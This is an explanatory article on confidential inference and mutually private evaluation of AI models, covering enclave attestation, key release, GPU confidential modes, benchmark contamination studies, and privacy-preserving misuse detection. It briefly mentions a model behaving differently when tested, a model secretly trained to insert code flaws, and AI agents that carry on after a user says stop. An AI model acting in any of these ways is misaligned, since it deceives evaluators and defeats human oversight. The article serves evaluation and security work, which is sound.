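# Confidential inference and mutually private evaluation: checking AI systems without disclosing them

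## Why testing a secret model is hard, and the tools that help

Confidential inference and mutually private evaluation are methods for checking an AI system without disclosing it. In confidential inference, a model runs inside protected hardware so that the machine's owner cannot read the model or the text it processes. In a mutually private evaluation, an outside party tests a model without seeing it and keeps the test questions hidden from the model's owner. Both methods borrow from older work in cryptography and computer security. They matter because customers, governments and independent testers want evidence about models that their owners keep secret.

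Suppose an evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models, has written 1,000 questions and published none of them, and a developer keeps its model's weights secret. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Both sides want a score that other people will believe. To produce one, they have to put the questions and the weights on the same computer, and the first difficulty is deciding whose computer to use.

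### What each side can lose

Most outside tests run through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which customers send text to a model on the developer's machines. All 1,000 questions therefore reach the developer in readable form. The developer can promise not to store them, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that it is unclear whether outside evaluators get the "zero data retention" terms that some developers offer to certain customers, or whether anyone could verify that a developer keeps to them. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, decided not to rely on such promises. They wrote a "semi-private" set for commercial models and kept a second set away from APIs, so OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set.

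The test questions are worth protecting for several reasons. A developer that has them can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) also notes that a private auditing firm could earn its income from its test questions as intellectual property, but only if its clients cannot copy them.

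If the developer instead sends the weights to the evaluator, the questions stay private, but the evaluator then holds a copy of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train. A thief or a careless employee could pass it to a rival, or to people who would strip out its safeguards. The evaluator would also see how the developer built the model, which developers have largely stopped publishing. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of mutually private testing on a Google DeepMind model. The researchers know of no outside evaluator that has ever received the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in readable form to protect a benchmark.

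Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as one side requiring something the other wants to keep private. The problem is *mutual* when this happens in both directions. The developer's requirement, which is less obvious than the evaluator's, is assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling secrets carefully. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but this exposes the evaluator's questions, which the developer has no real need to read.

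A neutral third party could hold both secrets. That would take no new technology, but the third party would know more than either side, and somebody would have to watch it. One could also question whether the evaluator should hide anything. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept the point but answer that developers could instead give evaluators deeper access and better information. Evaluators would waste some effort rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would keep their independence.

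### How much contamination matters

These precautions are worthwhile only if a leak does real damage. The damage here is benchmark contamination, in which test questions enter a model's training data and its score then partly reflects memory.

*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 31 models had already seen problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). The researchers gave each model part of the text of a problem and its solution, checked whether it could produce exactly the next few words, and repeated the test with reworded versions. A model that does much better on the original wording has probably seen it before. Roughly half of the models showed signs of having seen the problems, but mainly those in the benchmarks' *training* sets, which developers may use if they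 disclose it. The evidence for the test questions was weaker. The clearest case was a small model, Qwen-1.8B, which continued 25 MATH test problems correctly at every point sampled. Xu and colleagues also warned that a provider might train on questions sent through its API.

A controlled experiment shows that the effect of test contamination depends on how many copies of the test are in the training text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with solutions. With up to ten copies, scores stayed close to those of clean models, which had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated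 models scored practically zero, like the clean ones, because they had learned the answers but no mathematics.

Ten copies is not necessarily a safe number. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (individual weights), which is tiny by current standards, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. However, further training on fresh text diluted the effect, so my 1,000 questions might have no noticeable effect if they appeared only once in an enormous training corpus.

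 They would do more harm in the short, focused training that follows.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) gives figures for that later stage. It analyses results from copies of Llama 2, an open model, that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After a single pass through the questions, the copies scored about 6 percentage points higher on the original wording than on a paraphrase. After the standard dose, the gap was about 19 points.

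Their main finding, however, is reassuring, because 47 public models, most from 2023 and 2024, ranked almost identically on the original questions and on paraphrases (a correlation of 0.997). If every model has seen a benchmark about equally often, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. Only uneven contamination changes the order, and they could confirm such contamination in just 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark.

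Some newer models have memorized far more of a test than others. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, let four open models keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited the next questions in the test and their answers, including a typing error in the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while a DeepSeek model reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.17 to 68.55, and it fell from first of the four to last. ERNIE could surely have solved some of those items without having memorized them, so the lower score is better read as a lower bound on its ability.

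Frontier models are affected too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports probing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 software repair tasks. All of the models could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which it later re-examined.

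Nearly all of this evidence concerns benchmarks that anyone could download, so it shows how exposure affects a test but not how often questions in API logs end up in training data. Still, stable rankings are less reassuring to an evaluator testing for dangerous abilities than to someone reading a leaderboard. The evaluator wants to know whether a model crosses a threshold, and inflated scores would be just as misleading if every model had them.

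### Privacy, veracity and what a score gives away

Even if the questions stay secret, the developer could run the test on a specially cautious version of its model and sell a different one. Volkswagen did something similar by selling cars whose software detected emissions tests and adjusted the engine. Bucknall and colleagues note that an AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

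Trask and colleagues therefore separate two guarantees, privacy (who sees what) and veracity (whether the stated computation ran on the stated model and data). Either guarantee can hold without the other. A developer might delete every question but test the wrong model, or prove which model it ran but keep a copy of every question.

An earlier framework, presented by Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, makes finer distinctions. They start from the "copy problem", their term for how whoever shares information loses control over what the recipient does with it. They use "structured transparency" to mean arrangements that let people know only certain agreed things. It has five components, which they illustrate with a letter.

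| Component | In a letter | In the test with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | Neither side can read the other's material while the test runs |
| Output privacy | What the writer leaves out | Nobody can work back from the result to the questions or weights |
| Input verification | The signature | The weights and questions are the ones the two sides named |
| Output verification | The wax seal | The score came from the agreed computation |
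| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can change the rules alone |

Veracity covers the two verification rows. The two privacy rows differ because a perfectly sealed computer protects the inputs, but the result has to leave it and carries information. A total score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry about 10 bits. A list showing which questions the model got right can carry up to 1,000 bits, and the full answers can carry far more. If the developer receives those answers, it can guess many of the questions.

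Testing can also leak information about the model to the evaluator. Evaluators like to see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, because these make results less noisy. But researchers have used such probabilities to work out undisclosed facts about a model's internal dimensions. The two sides therefore have to negotiate the sealed computer's outputs as carefully as its inputs.

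### How an enclave proves what it is running

The most practical sealed computer at present is an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a part of a machine whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates so that the host (whoever owns or operates the machine, often a cloud company) cannot read it. Intel and AMD both build processors with this feature, called TDX and SEV-SNP respectively.

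Protection begins in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A host that removed and inspected the memory would find scrambled data.

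This prevents prying, but a distant evaluator still does not know what software the enclave is running. To identify the software, the machine takes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and altering a single character of the file changes the hash completely. Each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test.

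The chip then signs a report containing these measurements, a step called attestation. The host could replay an old report from a machine that has since changed, so the evaluator first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, which the report must include. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator uses this key to open an encrypted connection, so it knows that the connection ends inside the enclave it has just checked.

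The evaluator then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, looks for its nonce and compares every measurement with the value it expected. It releases the 1,000 questions into the enclave only if all the measurements match. The developer makes the same checks before it releases the weights.

A fingerprint shows that a machine is running a fixed piece of software, but not what that software does. Reproducible builds link the expected fingerprint to published source code, because anyone can rebuild the code and get an identical file with an identical fingerprint. An evaluator without the skill to do this can rely on others who have done it, since one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

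*RFC 9334*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), names the parts of this exchange. The machine under examination is the attester, and its report is evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides whether to trust the machine. The evaluator and the developer are both relying parties here, and each can act as its own verifier or delegate the work. If a relying party delegates, the IETF's draft standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) allows it either to give its nonce to the verifier to check or to check the nonce itself in the verifier's result.

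### Whom both sides still have to trust

Attestation shows which software an enclave is running, but not whether that software is safe. An enclave could correctly report that it is running a program that copies all its data to the internet. It could also leave remote login switched on, which would let an administrator change the program after the report was sent. Somebody has to read the code to rule out such weaknesses. This is awkward when the developer regards the code that runs its model as a trade secret, as well as the model itself.

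The trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Enclaves shrink it, mainly by removing the host's own software. In slides on SEV-SNP, AMD lists the components that its chips measure, including the security processor's boot loader and operating system, the processor's microcode and the customer's virtual machine. The cloud company's management software and its hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among many customers, are outside the trusted computing base.

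There is no way to avoid trusting the chip manufacturer. It holds the keys that certify each chip, and its lowest layers of firmware are closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. Some safeguards limit what it could do unnoticed. The attestation report shows the firmware version, an evaluator can refuse versions that are too old, and every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard for a host to single out a victim.

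Trask and colleagues conclude that the host and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. That seems too generous as a general rule, because a flaw in any trusted layer could break them without collusion, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. The manufacturers are more cautious. In the white paper presenting SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) asks readers to treat each description as a goal, not a guarantee of performance.

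### Cryptographic tools

Cryptography offers ways to reduce this dependence on hardware, and some of its tools also work well alongside enclaves.

The simplest tool is a commitment. The developer combines its weights with a long random number, computes a hash of the two and publishes the hash before the test. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't swap them without changing the hash. The evaluator can commit to its 1,000 questions in the same way, which stops it from replacing the hard ones later. The random number matters most when the secret is easy to guess. Without it, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. A commitment fixes the material but doesn't verify what anyone later computes with it.

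A zero-knowledge proof supplies that missing part. It convinces a sceptic that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, a person could prove they are old enough to enter a bar without showing the name and address on their driving licence. A developer could prove that it holds weights matching its published commitment, and that running them on a given question produces a given answer. Such a proof provides veracity and hides the weights, but takes a lot of computation for large models. It does not by itself hide the questions. Bucknall and colleagues found that two published designs for auditing with such proofs assumed the developer could see the whole audit.

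Secure multi-party computation hides the inputs of both sides. In the classic example, from the computer scientist Andrew Yao, two millionaires want to know which is richer without disclosing their fortunes. They could use an enclave, after both checking that it runs a program that compares two numbers, announces who is richer and deletes everything. Multi-party computation gets the same result by exchanging messages, with no special chip. In one common method, each side splits its secret number into random-looking shares, and the parties calculate with the shares and combine only those of the final result. Output privacy needs separate attention because a millionaire who could repeat the comparison with invented fortunes would need only about 20 rounds to place the other's wealth within one of a million equal brackets.

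Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted. The evaluator would encrypt its questions and send them to the developer, who would run the model on them and return answers that only the evaluator could decrypt. The developer would keep the weights and could not read the questions. It could still run the wrong model, so the evaluator would also need proof that the developer had used the right one. According to Trask and colleagues, homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while multi-party computation requires less computation but far more communication between the parties.

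## Confidential inference: running a model on machines whose owner cannot read it

Comparing two fortunes in an enclave takes very little computing power, but a large language model can need hundreds of gigabytes of memory and several graphics processors (GPUs), often in a data centre that someone else owns. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a white paper on running such a model inside enclaves, by the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It describes a reference design and its risks, and does not announce a product.

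### Three parties and two kinds of secret

The design has three parties. The model owner is the developer. The data owner is whoever sends text to the model, such as an ordinary customer or an evaluator with 1,000 secret questions. The service provider is the host, typically a cloud company.

The developer wants to hide the weights and the architecture (the layout of the model's mathematical operations) from the other two. The data owner wants to hide the prompts and the answers. The host has no secret of its own here, but it wants to assure its customers that it cannot read theirs.

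Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered homomorphic encryption too immature for inference at this scale. The weights and prompts therefore have to be readable somewhere, and the design makes them readable only inside the enclave.

The white paper distinguishes data confidentiality, which covers prompts and answers, from model confidentiality, which covers weights and architecture. A system can provide one without the other. A hospital that rents machines to run an openly published model needs to protect only its data. A developer that installs its model on a customer's own servers may need to protect only the model, because the customer already controls the machines and the prompts.

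A mutually private evaluation needs both. It also needs a way for the data owner to audit the program that handles its data, though the white paper lists this as optional. Without an audit, the data owner has to trust that the developer's program doesn't log the prompts. Many customers might accept that, but an evaluator is trying to hide its questions from the developer.

Keeping the model confidential also helps protect its weights against theft. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, and the top two, SL4 and SL5, aim to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. For models that need those levels, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a developer might want to keep such a model's weights inside enclaves from the start of training, so that even the developer's own staff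 could not read them directly.

### One request from start to finish

Before any user connects, the developer encrypts the finished weights and architecture and puts the files in ordinary cloud storage. The developer commonly uses two keys, one to encrypt the weights and another to encrypt the first key. The second key stays in a key management service, a server that stores keys and controls who may use them.

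The host then starts the enclave, which runs a general-purpose loader that can fetch, decrypt and run a model. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone who obtained the program file could extract them. This helps developers who regard their inference code as a trade secret. They can let everyone read the loader and check it with a reproducible build, since the architecture arrives later, in encrypted form, along with the weights.

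The loader now needs the key to the weights, and it gets it in five steps:

1. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and obtains an attestation report that contains the public key.
2. It sends the report and the encrypted weights key to the key management service. The host carries the messages over an encrypted connection that it cannot read.
3. The service checks the report's signature and compares the measurements with those of the software it has approved.
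4. If they match, the service decrypts the weights key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key and sends it back.
5. The loader recovers the weights key, decrypts the weights inside the enclave and loads the model.

The user's software makes a similar check before it sends a prompt. In the system that Stanford researchers built for *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025), the user's software requests attestation from both the main processor and the GPU, then compares the measurement of the enclave's software with a value the researchers had published.

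If everything matches, the user's software encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The loader decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls the two checks, the developer's and the user's, mutual attestation.

The white paper also allows a simpler arrangement, in which the host decrypts each prompt before passing it to the enclave. This still protects the weights, but the host can read every conversation. A customer who knows only that a model runs in an enclave therefore cannot tell whether the prompts are private.

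Prompts may also need protection in more than one place. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post published with the white paper, Anthropic explains that its own systems need readable prompts on two servers, one that turns the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and one that runs the model. The post describes protection for only the second server.

### Who controls the key

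The key management service gives the key that decrypts the weights to any software its policy approves, so whoever controls the policy can gain access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the service.

The easiest choice is the cloud company's own key service, in an account that belongs to the developer. But the cloud company could bypass the service's rules, and an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could approve themselves with a simple edit. Running a key service on its own machine avoids both problems, but the developer then has to build the service securely and write code to check attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong. The third choice is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's two highest levels effectively require this, but it is hard to do with some current enclaves because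 they have no permanent storage for a key.

Anthropic is also exploring key services run by other parties, who would examine the trusted code themselves. This could suit a mutually private evaluation well, because the evaluator could use its own key service to decide which software can decrypt its questions, and the developer could do the same for the model's weights.

The policy also needs maintenance. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* explains that changes to the measured software can change the key-release decision, so someone has to approve each new version and withdraw approval from old ones. If a developer retires a loader because of a security flaw but leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

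### A standard form for the conditions

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest as an open standard for writing these release conditions. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says it lets a customer run the machines while the model provider sets the conditions for using its weights.

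A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the measurements and hardware evidence a machine must supply to unlock them. The developer and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The service releases the weights key in much the same way as in the five steps above. It also sends a nonce and can require evidence from the GPU. It seals the key to the machine that supplied the evidence, so anyone who submits another machine's report receives a key they cannot open.

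The manifest also makes permission temporary. The protected software must renew its authorisation at set intervals or else stop serving the model and wipe the key. A developer could then withdraw a model already on a customer's machines, which a contract alone cannot do. However, Siddique warns that the reference code can record that a permission has lapsed without proving that a real machine has erased anything from memory. The software also needs a reliable clock, because a host that could slow the clock might postpone the expiry.

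Siddique demonstrated the release decision with a public example that released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. This is weak evidence that the standard protects real weights, because the attestation was synthetic and the key was a placeholder. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the example runs the key service and the workload together in one ordinary Python process, with no enclave. The reference code passes the standard's 91 test cases, but these use made-up certificates for the processors and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

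OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. That is better evidence, but confirming it requires the hardware. Even with a perfect implementation, an attacker who extracts a signing key from a chip could use it to sign fake reports that look exactly like real ones.

### Extending the enclave to the GPU

The enclave begins on the computer's main processor, but a separate device, the GPU, does most of the model's arithmetic. The weights and prompts have to move between the two, so protecting only the main processor would leave them exposed in transit and on the GPU.

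NVIDIA introduced a protected mode for its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell generation. Like the main processor, these GPUs can sign attestation reports. The enclave on the main processor encrypts everything it sends to the GPU, which decrypts it into a protected region of its memory. The data in that region is not encrypted. Yin and Wang (2026) explain in *The Serialized Bridge* that a hardware firewall keeps the host out instead, which lets the GPU work at nearly full speed. The protected mode also restricts debugging and measuring tools, because these could reveal what the GPU is doing.

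The white paper describes a stricter variant in which only the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) can decrypt the data. The main processor passes along data it cannot read, so it needs no enclave of its own.

Other accelerators have no protected mode. A developer can attach one to the enclave on the main processor, either with hardware controls that block all other access to the accelerator or by treating the whole virtual machine as the enclave. In both cases the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the approach is "not airtight".

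Anthropic was working on a version of this second approach in June 2025. This version puts a small trusted loader in a separate virtual machine, and the rest of Anthropic's inference software treats the loader as a "virtual accelerator". The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them. Anthropic can then change most of its software often without weakening the protection.

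Good methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator did not yet exist, so Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor. This would protect the weights from a break-in elsewhere in Anthropic's software, but everyone would still have to trust the host. Anthropic called the work early research and said it was too soon to predict what features would result.

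### How many GPUs fit inside

The white paper does not cover the connections between accelerators, although the largest models need several accelerators. For its Hopper generation, NVIDIA addressed this by assigning a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer. Blackwell servers can encrypt the traffic between GPUs, and NVIDIA supports confidential computing across up to eight GPUs at a time.

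Eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for roughly 2 trillion weights at one byte each, with a little left for the data the model produces as it runs. The white paper estimated that the largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, so the limit would have affected only the very largest. A model can in principle be split across several servers, but confidential mode blocks the fast direct connection between GPUs in different servers. NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs. During 2026 the company reported that production was increasing and that manufacturers were shipping systems.

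Customers who share an eight-GPU server must again place some of the trust in the host that enclaves were meant to remove. The host runs software called Fabric Manager, which divides the GPUs into sets of one, two, four or eight and programs the routes between them. Yin and Wang ran two customers side by side, and each saw only its own two GPUs. But a customer cannot use attestation to check Fabric Manager or the routes it sets.

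### What the protection costs

In July 2026 NVIDIA measured how much confidential mode slows down Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights, on a B300 server. It ran the same tests with the mode on and off, using prompts of two lengths and 1,024-token answers, and varied the number of requests the server handled at once.

| Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost, 8,192-token prompts |
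|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

These losses of 1.0% to 7.5% are small, but NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, measured them using serving software patched for confidential mode. Measurements from outside the company show how much the patches matter.

The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down. Yin and Wang found that large matrix multiplications, the main work of a language model, ran at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the main processor and the GPU. Data moved to the GPU at about 11 gigabytes per second instead of 55, and each instruction took longer to send.

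Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, timed those instructions on the slightly older B200. Sending the GPU one unit of work took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. vLLM, a common serving program, sends about 185 units per step, in which the model produces the next token for the requests it is handling. The expected delay per step is 185 × 12 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds. In a test with a small model, confidential mode lengthened each step by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and throughput fell by a third.

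This delay is roughly the same however many requests the server handles together, so it matters less on a busy server. Software can also record a sequence of instructions and send it as one unit. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows it further, and software cannot remove that slowdown.

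Ordinary serving software makes the slowdown worse because its designers assumed that copying data is fast. It tries to copy the results of one step while the GPU starts the next, but in confidential mode the copies wait in a queue. Yin and Wang report that vLLM's default settings reduce throughput on a B300 by 13% to 27%. In one test, switching off this overlap raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, recovering 57% of the loss relative to an unprotected machine, which produced 4,522.

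Asad and Grunseid tested the same Qwen model as NVIDIA, on eight B200 GPUs. With answers of 256 tokens, throughput fell by 11.1% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens and by 1.9% for prompts of about 32,000. Another large model lost 1.5% to 3% of its throughput in a well-tuned setup with longer answers. An unpatched program on a single GPU lost 34% to 39%.

These researchers are independent of NVIDIA but have a commercial interest, since they work for Confidential.ai and Phala, which both sell confidential computing. Yin and Wang also ran most of their tests only once, because they had the B300 server for a limited time. Still, the results make NVIDIA's figures believable for a carefully tuned service, and suggest that anyone who installs standard software and turns on confidential mode could lose several times as much. The loss may be larger on faster chips. The same software lost about 10%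 on a slower Blackwell GPU and 26% on the B300, because the faster chip shortened the computation but not the communication delays.

These percentages matter less to an evaluator than to a company serving millions of users. A test with short answers is among the cases with larger slowdowns, but even a 15% slowdown hardly matters for 1,000 questions. The time needed to load the model may be more noticeable. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a model of about 120 billion weights with the default software, and 8.4 seconds after rewriting the loading process.

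### What can still go wrong

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic ones, which come with the components, and introduced ones, which builders create in a particular system. The systemic risks include flaws in the processor or GPU, physical tampering, and side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from clues such as timing. A supplier could also deliver a compromised part, or someone could steal the keys that sign attestation reports. Builders can install security updates promptly and, for the most sensitive models, pay experts to look for unknown flaws, but they cannot remove these risks by writing better code.

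Builders have more control over the introduced risks. They might leave the enclave in debug mode, which would let an attacker watch it work, or make a mistake in the code that reads incoming files. They might write a key policy that approves too much. An attacker who broke into the computer used to build the loader could add malicious code before anyone measured the loader. A thief could also store stolen files that are still encrypted and wait for a way to break the encryption.

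NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives a similar warning about the company's design for running secret models on customers' machines. NVIDIA says the design stops a host's administrator from reading the enclave's memory, but does not protect against malicious software supplied by the developer, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs prompts, a corrupt key administrator, side channels or physical attack. The host can also switch the machine off.

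In the white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the program in the enclave, whereas NVIDIA expects that the parties will often agree on signed files and logging rules without full access to one another's code. NVIDIA suggests source review or an outside audit where the stakes are higher. Signed files and logging rules may be enough for a company with a contract and a long relationship with its supplier. An evaluator should ask for an audit, because a developer's unaudited program is an obvious place for test questions to leak.

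### Which software ran, and which model

By itself, confidential inference verifies which software ran. In the white paper's design, this does not identify the model, because the loader can run many models and its measurement is the same for all of them. To show which model answered, the loader would also have to hash the weights and include the hash in the signed report.

Knowing exactly which weights ran would not show that the model is safe. If a developer had secretly trained a model to insert flaws into computer code, it would pass attestation as easily as a harmless one.

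Anthropic has suggested that a future loader could reject any request not signed by a safety classifier, a program that screens text for dangerous content. Attestation could then give a remote party evidence that this rule was in force. Someone would still have to test how many dangerous requests the classifier missed.

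## Private inference services and detecting misuse without reading conversations

A safety classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an ordinary researcher, but together they might be preparation for a cyberattack.

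To connect the two conversations, someone has to keep the first until the second arrives. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Businesses with strict privacy rules can apply for Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI checks each interaction separately and doesn't keep the text.

Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required 30 days of storage and promised not to train on the data. In a risk report, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for catching attacks that span several requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not show that 30 days was the right number. Many regulated companies accepted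 the security argument but still couldn't use the models, because letting another company hold sensitive data would have required them to notify their customers and rewrite contracts.

Both developers have since built systems that search stored conversations for misuse while keeping their own staff from reading them.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI previewed its system on 19 August 2026 in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It works in four steps:

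1. The customer's conversations go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI staff do not have.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions together. They look for people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as research. They also look for AI agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop.
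3. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI staff receive its category and severity but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and may choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, a policy newsletter from the same week, the systems discard the data after analysis and keep only the signals about abuse.

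The customer's keys protect stored conversations, but OpenAI's software has to read the text during the scan, and something has to stop employees from reading it then. The August announcement does not mention an enclave or attestation that would let a customer check that employees can't read the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that nobody outside OpenAI could test the central claim until the company published a technical white paper, planned for September.

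OpenAI's developer documentation now refers to that white paper. It lists two forms of Private Safety Processing and a third setting, which allows human review.

| Setting | Where the conversations are | Can OpenAI staff read flagged text? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | No |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on infrastructure OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
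| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep flagged conversations | Yes |

OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, and use one of the other two settings instead. It can impose Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". A customer's privacy therefore depends on OpenAI's judgement of that customer as well as on the technology.

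### Private Inference

Private Safety Processing limits who can read conversations in storage, but the model also has to process each prompt to answer it. Private Inference is OpenAI's attempt to protect the text at that stage, using confidential computing (described in the previous section) to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI.

OpenAI introduced its private inference service at its DevDay event on 29 September 2026. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model runs in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". According to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's product page describes confidential computing combined with strict, verifiable controls, and lists the service as alpha with no price.

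When the test began, OpenAI had not disclosed how it built the service, who was testing it or when it would launch, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. The project's leader, named only as Shekar, said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential computing capacity to expand. An outsider would still need to know which chips the service uses, whether anyone can rebuild its software, and who compares the attested measurements with the expected ones.

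The two services also have to work together. If OpenAI cannot read a prompt while the model runs, its safety software must either run inside an enclave too or examine a copy of the prompt elsewhere. Customers should want attestation to cover the safety software as well as the software that runs the model.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and released a test version on 23 November. Business customers must still keep 30 days of conversations from the Mythos and Fable models, but they can now store them in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so it was willing to accept weaker detection for a few months.

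Bloomberg reporter Metz writes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that software run by the cloud company occasionally scans the stored data, for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds a possible attack, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversations concerned. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the underlying data.

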